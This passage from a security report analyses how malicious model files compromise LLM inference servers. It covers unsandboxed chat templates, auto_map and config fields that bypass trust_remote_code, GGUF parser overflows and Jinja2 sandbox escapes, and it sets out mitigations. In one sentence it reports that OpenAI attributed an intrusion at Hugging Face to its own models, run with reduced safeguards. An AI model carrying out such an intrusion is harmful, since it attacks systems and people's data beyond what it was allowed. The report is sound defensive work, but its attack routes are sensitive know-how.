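3. Anyone who knowingly runs a stranger's code, with those alternatives available, accepts the consequences.
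4. An operator who loads an untrusted model therefore accepts that its template may run code, and the server has no flaw to fix.

The first premise is true, but the second is weaker than it looks because a repository's name is poor evidence of its contents. Isolation helps, but an attacker inside the server can still reach the prompts and any passwords or keys the server needs.

The third premise depends on the word "knowingly". A TorchServe user who has read the policy knows that the archive contains Python, but a GGUF user sees the template as a text field in the file's metadata. Few people would guess that this field can start a program on their server. GGUF users have agreed to use the model, and perhaps to accept bad answers from it, but not to run whatever commands its publisher chose.

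SGLang also has a setting through which operators seem to give this consent. It is SGLang's version of Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code`, which is meant to control whether Python code from a model repository may run. SGLang's documentation says some rerankers may require it. An operator who leaves it off can reasonably expect that code from the model's files will not run. But in Wiz's account of the attack, the start-up command does not turn the setting on, and the malicious template still runs.

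Other projects have accepted that breaking such a promise is a flaw, even when the victim chose the malicious file. In the vLLM entry that scored 8.8, for example, two of vLLM's model files turned the trust setting on for some components after the operator had explicitly turned it off. OSV's *PyTorch* records another case, in which PyTorch's loader ran code in a mode that its documentation described as safe. The reporter objected that people used this mode because they already knew the ordinary one was unsafe.

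CVE-2024-34359 made the danger public in 2024, so a company with a security team could fairly be expected to know by 2026 that a chat template is a program. The same expectation applies at least as strongly to the maintainers, who chose Jinja2 and could read in its documentation that it has a sandbox for untrusted templates. They could also fix the problem with far less work. Changing the environment in one function protected every user who upgraded, whereas without that change each operator would have had to inspect every template or avoid unfamiliar publishers.

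Operators remain responsible even after the maintainers fix the renderer. A server that reads complicated files from strangers will probably have other bugs, so llama.cpp's advice to isolate untrusted models is sound. An operator who ignores it and exposes the server to the internet also risks the data of people who had no say in which model the server loaded.

But good advice to operators does not repair the software. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws that two researchers at the security company Cyera found in llama.cpp. They began reporting the flaws in July 2025, and the maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix. When the researchers checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten were still open. They do not say that the policy on untrusted models was the reason. Some of the attacks used web requests to the server and did not need a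 malicious model, so operators who had chosen their models carefully would still have been exposed to them.

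## Code that runs through tokenizer and configuration files

A malicious chat template does nothing until the server renders it, but other parts of a model's files can run an attacker's code earlier, while the server is loading the model. A template sandbox does not stop these attacks. Some get the server to import Python code that a configuration file names. Others use malformed data to corrupt the memory of the program that reads it.

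### How a configuration file names Python code

A model's weights need code that defines how to calculate with them. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many inference servers build on, includes this code for hundreds of model designs. The library reads the design's name from the model's `config.json` and picks the matching Python class. A developer whose new design isn't in the library can publish its code in the same repository as the weights.

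The library finds that code through an entry called `auto_map`, which pairs each kind of object a program might request with a Python file and a class in it. In a harmless example from Clay-Atlas (2024), the entry for a modified Mistral-7B lists three versions of the model (a bare one, one that generates text and one that classifies it) and points each to its own class in one custom file. When a program requests the text-generating version, the library looks it up in `auto_map`, fetches the file and imports it.

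Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom. A malicious file can therefore define a working model class and also contain a few lines that run during the import, before the model processes any tokens.

Tokenizers and configurations can also have custom code, according to Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models*. A tokenizer has its own `auto_map` entry. A January 2026 code change, SemanticDiff's *Fix tokenizer auto_map being ignored for custom models*, fixed a bug that made Transformers skip this entry even when the user had allowed custom code.

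An `auto_map` entry can also point to a file in a different repository, so someone who reads every file in the first repository may never see the code that runs.

### What trust_remote_code is meant to control

The `trust_remote_code` setting is meant to control whether the library runs code from a model repository. It is off by default, and the library should then use only its built-in code. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read, because that code will run on their own machine.

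Once a user turns the setting on, the repository's code runs without a sandbox and can do anything the user's account can do. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware, but its *Loading models* page still warns users to take extra care with custom models.

The setting applies only to Python files, so it does not stop a malicious chat template from running code, as the SGLang flaw showed, or a malformed file from corrupting memory.

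An older version of this problem comes from pickle, a storage format that can run code when a program reads it. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights in this format, so the weights file itself can carry the attack. PyTorch added a restricted reading mode, which had the bypass mentioned earlier. Transformers now loads weights in the Safetensors format when they are available. Safetensors removes the danger from the weights file but not from the configuration files and template beside it.

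### Configuration files that bypassed the setting

CVE-2026-5241 was a flaw in how Transformers loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue's configuration contains the configuration of a second model, which Transformers also has to load. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` for this inner load from the downloaded `config.json`. The model's publisher could therefore turn the setting on for the inner model even when the user had explicitly turned it off. Version 5.5.0 of Transformers fixed the flaw.

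CVE-2026-4372 involved a longer chain, which Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces through the library:

1. When Transformers read a model's `config.json`, it copied every field onto an object in memory. This included fields that the developers meant only for the library's internal use.
2. One internal field selected the software for attention, the calculation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. Since March 2025, the library had been able to download such software from Hugging Face's site in packages called kernels.
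3. If the field's value had the form of a repository name, the library assumed that it referred to a kernel.
4. The library downloaded the Python package from that repository and imported it without consulting `trust_remote_code`.

The developers had already written two protections for these fields. One deleted the internal field when the library saved a configuration, and the other overrode a public version of the field when the library read a configuration. Neither removed the internal field from a file that someone else had written.

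The attacker's code ran before the loading call returned, and the victim saw no warning. The `config.json` named a repository but contained no code, so a scan of the model's own files for malicious Python would have found nothing.

Pluto Security says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) instead lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto's range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the code change that introduced the flaw, which Hugging Face released in version 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025. Tools that rely on the OSV record may therefore flag some older installations that do not have the flaw.

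Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeated. It counted only about 1.7 million downloads of the `kernels` package. Downloads are a poor measure of machines, since one download can end up in a container image that runs on thousands of servers, but even allowing for that, the larger figure is a very poor guide to how many machines were exposed. Pluto argues that `kernels` is most common on GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable credentials, and this is a fair point about the damage per machine. But Pluto also describes the package as the default for every GPU inference setup, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million downloads.

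Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto first reported the flaw. The fix stops configuration files from setting two internal fields. Pluto criticises this blocklist because it protects only against fields already known to be dangerous, and would prefer an allowlist. The fix also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. This second change is stronger because it still works if an attacker finds another way to supply a repository name.

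The release notes mentioned the fix in one item about kernels, with no severity or CVE identifier. The public record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the release. Nearly three months after the fix, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs. Operators who upgraded only as far as 5.3.0 were still exposed to the LightGlue flaw.

An operator can check old downloads by searching their `config.json` files for the internal field named in the title of the CVE record. Transformers deletes this field when it saves a configuration, so a downloaded file that contains it is suspicious.

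### Checks in the wrong place

vLLM had three flaws of its own in this area. It used a Transformers function that fetches and imports the class named in an `auto_map` entry. That function ran whatever code it found, so each part of vLLM that called it had to check the user's setting first.

CVE-2025-66448 came from a missing check in vLLM's configuration class for a Nemotron model that handles images and text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes an attack that uses two repositories. The victim loads the first, which looks harmless, but its `auto_map` entry makes vLLM fetch malicious code from the second. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

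CVE-2026-22807 was a broader flaw in vLLM. When choosing a class for a model, vLLM read the `auto_map` entries in the model's configuration and imported the code they named, again without checking. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the code ran when the server started, before it handled any request, so the attacker needed no access to the server's API. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

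In the next flaw, CVE-2026-27893, two of vLLM's model files turned the setting on regardless of the operator's choice. One file loaded the vision component of a Nemotron model, and the other the image processor for Kimi K2.5. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes were in place but covered different code paths. vLLM 0.18.0 fixed the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* appears to describe the same flaw under another identifier, so a count of CVEs could wrongly suggest four flaws.

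According to OSV's version lists, every vLLM release before 0.18.0 had at least one of these flaws. The setting still blocked custom code on the paths that checked it, but operators could not rely on it to make an untrusted model safe to load.

Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, had a similar problem. It checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then decided what to import in a separate step. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways to make the import step run code that the check missed. The flaws have three CVE identifiers.

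| Flaw | How code got past the check | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The import step built a file name from an empty setting and loaded a file of that name, which the check had not treated as custom code | A victim who loaded the attacker's repository |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and the publisher changed the repository between them | A first or forced download at the right moment |
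| CVE-2026-44513 | The check looked in the wrong repository, or did not run because the model was already on disk | A caller who named the attacker's repository as a source of code, or a local copy with a malicious component |

The timing attack is less practical than the others. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker could not expect to catch a particular victim. But the publisher of a popular repository could repeatedly make the change and quickly undo it, and would eventually catch some of the people downloading the repository.

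CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants, which another researcher reported. Two of them work only if the victim's program names the attacker's repository as a source of custom code. The third is more worrying for companies that keep local copies of models, because the library never ran its check on local folders. A malicious component in the copy would therefore run even with the setting off.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* attributes CVE-2026-44513 to the placement of the check inside the download function. Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library imports code. This is a better design than vLLM's series of repairs because a single check at that point covers every path that leads to an import, including paths developers add later.

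The flaws became widely known only on 27 July 2026, when Zaban and Shani published their account. They date the fixed release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, dates it to 1 May. Anyone who had updated since early May was already protected when the account was published.

Zaban and Shani also found a weakness in Transformers that affects users who turn on `trust_remote_code`. Some loading paths look up a repository's latest version once for the configuration and again for the code. A publisher can add malicious code to the repository between the two lookups, so the user runs code they did not review. The library prints a warning about the new file but still runs it.

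Neither Pluto nor Zaban and Shani report a victim of the flaws they found, but both cite other attacks. Pluto cites a malicious Hugging Face repository that recorded roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours in May 2026, although its victims had to run a script themselves. Zaban and Shani cite an intrusion at Hugging Face in July, in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. OpenAI attributed that intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. These cases show that malicious repositories can reach many people and that data files can start a serious intrusion, but they are not evidence that anyone has used the Transformers or Diffusers flaws.

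### Memory corruption in GGUF parsers

The llama.cpp server is written in C and C++ and does not import Python classes from a model's files, so `trust_remote_code` does not apply to it. But it has to parse the GGUF file, and a C or C++ program can write past the end of its allocated memory unless the programmer prevents it. An attacker can try to cause this by choosing the sizes recorded in the file.

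In June 2025, llama.cpp (2025) published an advisory about CVE-2025-49847, a flaw in how it handled the vocabulary, the list of text pieces that the token numbers stand for. To look up a token's text, one part of the program provides a buffer (a block of memory of known size) and another part copies the text into it. The program checked whether the text was longer than the buffer before copying it.

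The check failed for extremely long tokens because the program converted their length to a signed 32-bit integer, which has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. A length one byte greater wraps around to −2,147,483,648. Any buffer size is greater than a negative number, so the check passed, and the program copied more than two billion bytes into a buffer that might have room for a few dozen.

The copy overwrites whatever comes after the buffer. If this includes an address the program will use to find its next instruction, an attacker who chooses the bytes well may be able to redirect the program to their own code. The advisory lists code execution as a possible result but reports only a crash.

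This flaw is also much more likely to cause a crash than to let an attacker run code. Writing two billion bytes would usually reach memory the program is not allowed to write to, and the operating system would stop the program. The file would also need a token more than two gigabytes long, which should be easy to notice because most normal vocabulary entries are only a few characters long.

The program converts every token to text while loading a model, so the flaw could be triggered before the first request. Build b5662 fixed it by comparing the two sizes as unsigned integers.

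Later flaws in the same project look more useful to an attacker. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a calculation whose result was too small, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of that memory. The attacker chooses those bytes, and an overflow of this size may not crash the program immediately. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records a similar, earlier error in the same function. The developers had fixed that error but missed some cases, which build b8146 fixed in 2026.

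According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a file with specially chosen tensor dimensions could also make llama.cpp compute a size of 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program's memory checks then used the wrong figure. Build b7824 fixed this bug.

In May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more flaws in GGUF parsing, some of them in the project's Python reader. Someone who wants to inspect a suspicious file without running it would naturally use such a reader, so inspection tools may need isolation too.

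Memory corruption is harder to exploit reliably than a template or an imported Python file. A malicious Python file behaves much the same on every machine that imports it, while an exploit for a memory flaw often depends on the exact build of the program and its memory layout, which modern operating systems randomise. However, operators have no trust setting that can block attacks on memory flaws.

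### What "tokenizer payload" means

Accounts of malicious model files sometimes refer to a payload in the tokenizer. The phrase can mean any of three things, and they need different defences:

1. **A chat template stored with the tokenizer's settings.** The payload is a template, and it runs during rendering, as in the llama-cpp-python and SGLang attacks. Neither relied on a flaw in a tokenizer.
2. **Python code for a custom tokenizer.** An `auto_map` entry names the class, and the code runs when the library imports it to load the tokenizer.
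3. **Malformed vocabulary data.** The payload is an entry that the parser mishandles, as in CVE-2025-49847.

An attacker may also be able to exploit a tokenizer flaw without a malicious model file. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes a memory error in llama.cpp that specially written input text could trigger while the program split it into tokens. The attacker could therefore be a client who sends a prompt to a server running a genuine model.

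A `tokenizer_config.json` file can contain both a template and an `auto_map` entry. A server could therefore render the template in a sandbox but still import malicious tokenizer code from the same folder, and that code would have full access to the machine.

| Route | Where the payload is | When it runs | Setting that should stop it | Does a template sandbox help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template that runs code | GGUF metadata, `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` | Rendering | None in the model loader | Yes |
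| Custom model or tokenizer class | A Python file that `auto_map` names, possibly in another repository | Loading | `trust_remote_code` turned off | No |
| Kernel package, as in CVE-2026-4372 | A Python package in a repository that `config.json` names | Loading | `trust_remote_code` turned off, but only from Transformers 5.3.0 | No |
| Malformed GGUF data | The vocabulary, other metadata or the tensor table | Usually loading | None; the operator needs a fixed build | No |
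| Pickle weights | The weights file | Loading | PyTorch's restricted reading mode | No |

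## Sandboxing the template engine and isolating the server

The most direct defence against a chat template that runs code is to render it in Jinja2's sandboxed environment, as llama-cpp-python and SGLang now do. But researchers have found several ways out of the sandbox, and a template inside it can still use up the server's processor time and memory. Operators can limit the damage by isolating the server from the rest of their systems.

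### What the sandbox refuses

A template in the sandbox can still loop over messages, test their roles and trim spaces from their text. Jinja's documentation describes one use for the sandbox, an internal reporting system whose users write their own e-mail templates.

The sandbox's source code, reproduced in config-ninja's *jinja2.sandbox*, blocks every attribute whose name begins with an underscore. These include most of the internal attributes that a template could use to get from a harmless value to the operating system. The code also blocks a few attributes with ordinary names, such as the one that lists a class's ancestors, and every attribute of the objects Python uses to represent compiled or running code.

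By contrast, the sandbox lets a template call any function it can reach, unless a developer has marked that function as unsafe. In an example from Jinja's documentation, a sandboxed template can call a function that returns a greeting, but it gets an error if it tries to access the function's compiled code. The protection therefore depends on keeping dangerous functions out of the template's reach. If a server passes its templates a function that deletes files, the model's publisher can write a template that calls it.

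Some developers have thought the sandbox was stricter than it is. In February 2026, the developers of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, corrected a code comment that described the sandbox as blocking all access to attributes and methods (SemanticDiff displays the change). They corrected it because it could lead others to trust templates they shouldn't.

The sandbox also replaces Python's `range` function, which templates use to repeat a loop a set number of times. The replacement raises an error above 100,000 items. Arithmetic is unrestricted by default, but a developer can intercept individual operators. The documentation's example disables the power operator, which can turn two small numbers into an enormous one.

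The immutable variant also blocks methods that change a list, set or dictionary, such as those that append, remove or update items. The server passes the conversation to the template as ordinary Python objects. If a template could delete a message from the list, the message would also be missing for any code that used the same list afterwards, such as code that writes a log. Before version 3.1.5, released in December 2024, the variant did not block two methods that remove items from lists.

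Hugging Face announced chat templates for Transformers on 3 October 2023. On 13 November, *Add version check for Jinja* (Matt and amyeroberts, 2023) edited the function that compiles them, which already imported the immutable sandbox. Transformers was therefore using that sandbox about six months before llama-cpp-python's fix. During that time, the same malicious file could have failed with an error in Transformers and run commands in llama-cpp-python.

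### A forbidden lookup, step by step

The attack path described earlier starts by taking a constant, reading its class and then reading the class's parent. In the sandbox, it goes as follows:

1. The compiled template does not read the attribute directly. It calls the environment's lookup method and passes it the constant and the attribute's name, `__class__`.
2. The lookup method fetches the attribute from Python, which returns the class.
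3. The method checks whether the result is one of Python's string-formatting methods, which need special treatment. A class is not.
4. The method checks the attribute's name. It begins with an underscore, so the check fails.
5. The method discards the class and gives the template an undefined value instead. This value carries an error message saying that access to the attribute is unsafe.
6. The template tries to read the parent class from the undefined value. Jinja2 raises a security error, and rendering stops.

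The template never receives the class, so it can't follow the rest of the path. If the template had only printed the undefined value, it would have produced empty output and no error, so a clean server log is weak evidence that there was no escape attempt.

When `message` is a dictionary, an expression such as `message.content` finds an item instead of an attribute, and the lookup method does not check item names. A sandboxed template can therefore read everything in the dictionaries it receives, so a server should not put passwords or other users' data in them.

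### Escapes from the sandbox

The known escapes all come from the way Python formats strings. A Python format string is text with placeholders, and a placeholder can name an attribute of the value that will fill it. When a template called a string's `format` method, Python read those attributes directly instead of through the sandbox's lookup method. *Be Careful with Python's New-Style String Format* (Ronacher, 2016) explained that this let a template retrieve information it should not have had. Ronacher, Jinja's author, released a fix the same day that applied the sandbox's rules to placeholders too.

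The table follows the release dates in Jinja's *Changes*.

| Fixed in | Flaw | How the template got past the check | What else the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8.1, December 2016 | No CVE in the release notes | A string's `format` method read attributes named inside the string | Nothing |
| 2.10.1, April 2019 | CVE-2019-10906 | A closely related method, `format_map`, did the same | Nothing |
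| 3.1.5, December 2024 | CVE-2024-56326 | The template passed a reference to a format method to other code, which called it | A filter that calls its argument |
| 3.1.5, December 2024 | CVE-2024-56201 | The compiler mishandled special characters in the template's file name | Control of the file name |
| 3.1.6, March 2025 | CVE-2025-27516 | The `attr` filter fetched a string's plain `format` method | Nothing |

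A filter is a function that a template applies to a value, for example to convert text to uppercase. MITRE's *CVE-2024-56326* notes that Jinja2 has no built-in filter that calls its argument, so the third flaw affected only applications that had added one. The file-name flaw is also hard to exploit through a malicious model, because the model's publisher does not normally choose the template's file name.

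CVE-2025-27516 is more serious for inference servers because the `attr` filter is built into Jinja2. NVD's *CVE-2025-27516* says that the attacker needs to control the content of a template, which the creator of any malicious model file does.

Four of the five escapes used a format method to make Python look up attributes by a route that the sandbox did not check. Each fix applied the existing check to one more route. The developers first covered `str.format` and later `str.format_map`. In Jinja 3.1.5, they moved the check from when a template calls a format method to when it obtains one, so that passing the method to other code no longer bypassed the check. Less than three months later, 3.1.6 closed a way of obtaining the method without triggering the check.

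As of June 2026, Jinja's changelog listed no release after 3.1.6. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) is a new record of the `attr` flaw from 2025, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) is a new record of the file-name flaw from 2024. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25526* (2026) describes a new escape in JinJava, a Java engine for similar templates. That escape does not affect servers that use Jinja2.

The sandbox has had five escapes in a little over eight years. That is a tolerable record in a language as open as Python, but the pattern of escapes gives little reason to think that the last one has been found. LangChain uses the sandbox by default, but its documentation calls it "a best-effort approach rather than a guarantee of security" and tells developers not to accept templates from untrusted sources.

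The sandbox's protection also depends on the installed version of Jinja2, a separate package from the inference server. An operator can run a patched version of SGLang with a version of Jinja2 that still has the `attr` flaw. The check that Matt and amyeroberts added to Transformers would not have caught this, because it rejected only version 3.0.0 and older. Operators should confirm that they have Jinja2 3.1.6 or later, especially in container images that nobody has rebuilt since early 2025.

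### What a template can do inside the sandbox

Jinja's documentation says that the sandbox alone "is not a solution for perfect security". It warns that templates can raise errors when the engine compiles or renders them, so the server has to catch these errors or it may crash. The sandbox also does not check the text that a template produces, so it does not block a template that adds hidden instructions to the prompt.

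The documentation's other main warning is that a small template can produce a huge amount of output. The limit on `range` does little to prevent this because it applies to each loop separately. Two nested loops of 100,000 items each make 10 billion passes, which produce about 10 gigabytes of text if each pass writes a single character. Jinja's developers advise running the application with limits on processor time and memory.

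vLLM had two flaws of this kind in 2025, and both started with a client's request instead of a model file. In CVE-2025-61620, the server accepted chat templates inside requests. A client could send one whose loops used so much processor time or memory that the server stopped responding to everyone.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* explains that blocking the request's template field would not have solved the problem, because a client could hide a template among the extra template arguments. The server merged these arguments into a dictionary of rendering options that included the template, and an argument replaced any existing option with the same name. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0. Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620* links the fix to the setting that now makes vLLM refuse templates from clients by default.

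The same merging step caused CVE-2025-62426, which version 0.11.0 still had. vLLM normally turns off the rendering option that makes the function also tokenize the finished text, but a client could turn it on through the extra arguments. Tokenizing a very long message then blocked the server's event loop, which handles all requests in turn, so every other user had to wait. The client did not need to supply a template. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) suggests hard-coding the option's value or checking the client's arguments against the template before using them. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

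GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) and *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) both record a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, so an attacker could stop the service but not read its data.

Jinja2's sandbox would not have stopped an attack that used the first flaw, because the sandbox permits loops. It was probably already in use, because OSV describes the rendering as the kind that Transformers performs, and Transformers had used the immutable sandbox since 2023. The flaw is easy to group with SGLang's, as The Hacker News did, because both involve a malicious Jinja2 template and an inference server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* may add to the confusion by attributing the first flaw to a lack of "validation and sandboxing".

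Even if a server refuses templates from clients, a publisher can still put enormous loops in the model's own template. The publisher would gain little, since the model would hang and the operator would probably delete it.

### Why unsandboxed rendering keeps recurring

llama-cpp-python and SGLang were not the only projects to render publishers' templates in a plain environment. LiteLLM, a library that gives applications a single interface to many models, had the same flaw in 2024. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-2952*, its function for Hugging Face chat templates used Jinja2's default environment, so a malicious `tokenizer_config.json` file could run Python commands. Version 1.34.42 switched to the immutable sandbox.

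One reason developers fail to sandbox templates is that Jinja2 doesn't do it by default. The plain and sandboxed classes produce the same output from ordinary templates, so tests pass and users get correct prompts even without the sandbox. The mistake shows only when somebody supplies a hostile template. Making the sandbox the default would prevent this, but it would also restrict the many websites whose developers write their own templates and don't need the protection.

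Another reason is that one project can contain several renderers. Someone who reviewed only SGLang's chat endpoint would have missed the flaw in its reranking code, and llama-cpp-python needed two separate changes. A malicious file may therefore be harmful only through certain endpoints, and the operator normally cannot tell from outside which ones.

A project can avoid the problem by giving all its endpoints one shared rendering function. Its automated checks can then flag any new use of the plain class. Each use is worth reviewing, though the plain class is fine for templates that the project's own developers wrote. The developers can also write a test that sends a template with a forbidden lookup to every endpoint and checks for a security error. Jinja's documentation has a harmless example that would work.

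### Limiting what the server can reach

When an attack gets through, its effects depend on what the server process can do. According to CERT/CC's notice on SGLang, an attacker could take over the host machine, move to other machines on the network, steal data or disrupt the service. An operator can make most of these harder without knowing which flaw the attacker will use.

**Low privileges.** The operator can run the server under its own account, without administrator rights, give that account read-only access to the model, and let it write to very few places. This would have made it harder for an attack like the one on SGLang to take over the machine. Without a second flaw, the attacker's code could not replace system programs or read other accounts' private files, but it could still read the prompts and answers passing through the server and stop the service. Peng's demonstration would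 still have worked, because it only created a file in the temporary folder, where any account can usually write.

Many operators run their servers in containers, which separate a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine. A container gives much weaker protection if the server runs as root inside it and can also write to the host's folders or control the container software.

Operators often pass passwords and access keys to a program as environment variables, which are named values the program receives when it starts. Any code inside the process can read them, so keeping secrets out of the environment limits what malicious code can steal. For example, a server needs its Hugging Face token only to download private models, so the operator can download the files in a separate step and then start the server without the token.

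If a server's environment variables contain credentials, a template attack can give the attacker access to a company's entire model collection instead of just that server. Removing the variables may not be enough on a rented cloud machine, because many cloud services give temporary credentials to any program that requests them from an internal network address. The operator needs to block that address or make sure the credentials grant no useful rights.

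A firewall can block nearly all outbound connections from an inference server, because the server mostly answers connections that other programs open and rarely needs to open its own once the model's files are on its disk. Attackers often make their code connect to a machine they control, because firewalls tend to be less strict about outbound traffic. Blocking outbound connections stops an attacker from using them to control the server interactively, send stolen data to an outside machine, download more tools or move on to other machines.

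Some servers need exceptions to a block on outbound connections. A server for models that accept images may have to fetch pictures from addresses in users' messages, and a very large model may run across several machines that have to communicate. The operator can allow those connections by name. Even with no outbound connections, an attacker who can send requests to the server can get data out by having the malicious code put it in the replies.

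Restricting outbound traffic also helps against several of the flaws in configuration files. CVE-2026-4372 and vLLM's Nemotron flaw both relied on the server fetching code from a second repository. If the server has no internet access, the attack fails while the model is loading, unless the code is already on disk. For an operator with time for only one of these three measures, this is probably the best choice, since it limits both data theft and movement to other machines.

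### Rendering in a separate process

Rendering a chat template takes only the messages, any tool descriptions and a few settings as input, and the output is one string. A server could therefore render templates in a small separate process with no access to the network, secrets or the GPU. The main process would send it these inputs and receive the finished prompt.

If a template escaped the sandbox in a separate rendering process, its code could read the conversation and change the prompt, though a malicious template can already change the prompt without escaping. The code could not reach the server's keys or main memory, so an attack like Beck's would have given the attacker far less. Other users' conversations would be safe only if each process handled a single request, because escaped code in a renderer that keeps running could read every conversation that passes through it. Starting a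 new process for each request delays every reply, so developers would have to decide how much separation is worth the delay.

Running the template renderer in a separate process also limits the damage from runaway loops. A memory limit on the whole server protects the rest of the machine, but the operating system may kill the server when it reaches the limit, which is what the attacker wanted. If the limit applies only to the renderer, only the request being rendered fails. The main process can also stop the renderer after a second or two. This setup would have contained CVE-2025-61620. To contain CVE-2025-62426, the tokenizer would also have to run outside the main process. A thread inside the main process would not work for this, because it shares the server's memory and Python has no safe way to force it to stop.

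The two processes must exchange plain data, such as text or JSON. Python's standard tools for passing objects between processes use pickle, so a reply from a compromised renderer could run the attacker's code in the main process.

Operators can't easily add such a renderer to someone else's server, but they can get a similar result by rendering a trusted template in their own program and sending the finished text to the server's plain completion endpoint, which does not use a chat template. Neither arrangement protects the main process from attacks while it loads the model, such as those through `auto_map` or malformed GGUF data, so the operator still needs to restrict the whole server.

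## Template engines with fewer features

Jinja2's sandbox blocks a template's access to Python objects in the server's memory. Most of the known escapes reached those objects by a route the sandbox did not check. Some inference servers avoid the problem by rendering chat templates in an engine that has no Python objects for a template to reach.

In Python, even a constant such as a string has an attribute that leads to its class, and from there to every other class in the program, so the sandbox has to block templates from reading it. In an engine written in C++, a string has no such attribute. It has only its text and a short list of operations that the developers wrote for it, so an attacker can use only those operations and any bugs in them.

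### llama.cpp, minijinja and Ollama

llama.cpp at first did not run chat templates at all. It had C++ code for a handful of common chat formats and used the template in the model file only to work out which format to apply. A malicious template could not run code there, but a model with a new format had to wait until somebody added it. The old function is still in the project's library, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post from the makers of another tool for running models locally.

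The change *Add Jinja template support (#11016)* gave llama.cpp a real template engine called minja, which operators had to switch on. In *minja.hpp*, its author, ochafik, says it includes only what the templates of major models need. It leaves out the statements that load other templates and most of Jinja2's filters, and it does not access files or the web.

llama.cpp has since replaced minja with its own engine. llama.cpp's documentation lists the types of value it supports: whole numbers, decimals, true or false, strings, lists, objects (sets of named values, as in JSON) and two kinds of empty value. The server converts the messages and tools to these types before the template runs. The built-in functions are written in C++, and a template that uses a missing one causes an error that the log can trace to a place in the template.

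minijinja is a version of Jinja in Rust, by Jinja2's original author. MiniJinja's documentation names Hugging Face, mistral.rs and LoRAX among the projects that use it for chat templates. It also lets a program give templates live objects with methods, so a careless developer could still expose something dangerous.

The Rust library llm-tokenizer, which formats and tokenizes chats, uses minijinja carefully. It converts the messages, tools and documents to plain data, and adds a few special markers and any extra arguments from the caller. The extra arguments can only become variables, so a client can't use them to replace the template, as clients could in vLLM (CVE-2025-61620). The library imitates common Python string methods because published templates rely on them. It rejects templates with invalid syntax on loading, but a call to a missing function fails only during rendering.

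Ollama uses Go's built-in template engine. According to Ollama's documentation, a template can read the system prompt, the user's prompt, the messages, the tools, the model's response and any text that should follow it. Go templates have a different syntax from Jinja, so somebody has to translate a model's Jinja template or choose an equivalent. A model imported without a template gets a default that passes the user's text to the model unchanged. This default cannot run an attacker's code, but it leaves out the markers that a chat model expects.

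Düzgün writes that the templates usually used to execute code do not work in C++ engines, because those engines do not render templates in Python. JFrog's *GGUF model attempting template injection for arbitrary code execution* says they do not run in Ollama either. JFrog also calls llama-cpp-python the only publicly known case of a GGUF template running code, but the SGLang flaw is now another. The same GGUF file can be harmless in llama.cpp's server but run code in a Python server that renders its template without a sandbox.

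### Which features templates need

Minimal template engines don't all support the same features, but their published feature lists overlap heavily. For example, tpt_jinja_chat supports loops, conditions, variables, a few dozen filters and tests, and a function for raising errors. The table lists the features that chat templates use and those that an engine could leave out.

| Feature | Use in chat templates | Could an engine drop it? |
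|---|---|---|
| Loops | Writing out each message and tool | No |
| Conditions and variables | Handling roles, reasoning settings and images | No |
| Macros (reusable blocks) | Describing tool parameters that contain other parameters | Possibly, but templates would become longer and nested parameters awkward |
| String methods and filters | Trimming spaces, removing old reasoning | No, but a short fixed list is enough |
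| Tool definitions | Telling the model which functions it can call | Only for models that do not call tools |
| Dates | Putting today's date in the system message | Yes, the server can pass the date as text |
| Raising errors | Rejecting conversations the model can't handle | Yes, if the server checks conversations itself |
| Loading other templates | Rarely needed, because most models have one self-contained template | Yes |
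| Python's internal attributes | None | Yes |

llm-tokenizer already does without two of these features, since it provides neither a date function nor one for raising errors. Dropping the error function saves little, because a template that calls it wants to stop anyway. Without it, the user gets a confusing message about an unknown function instead of the template author's explanation.

An engine could also limit loops to lists that the server supplies, which would prevent loops that run billions of times. But minja includes the `range` function even though its author adds only what major models need, so this limit would probably break some real templates.

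The last row of the table matters most for code execution. Formatting a conversation doesn't require the internal attributes that let attackers reach the operating system, so an engine can remove them without limiting honest template authors.

### Gemma 4 as a test case

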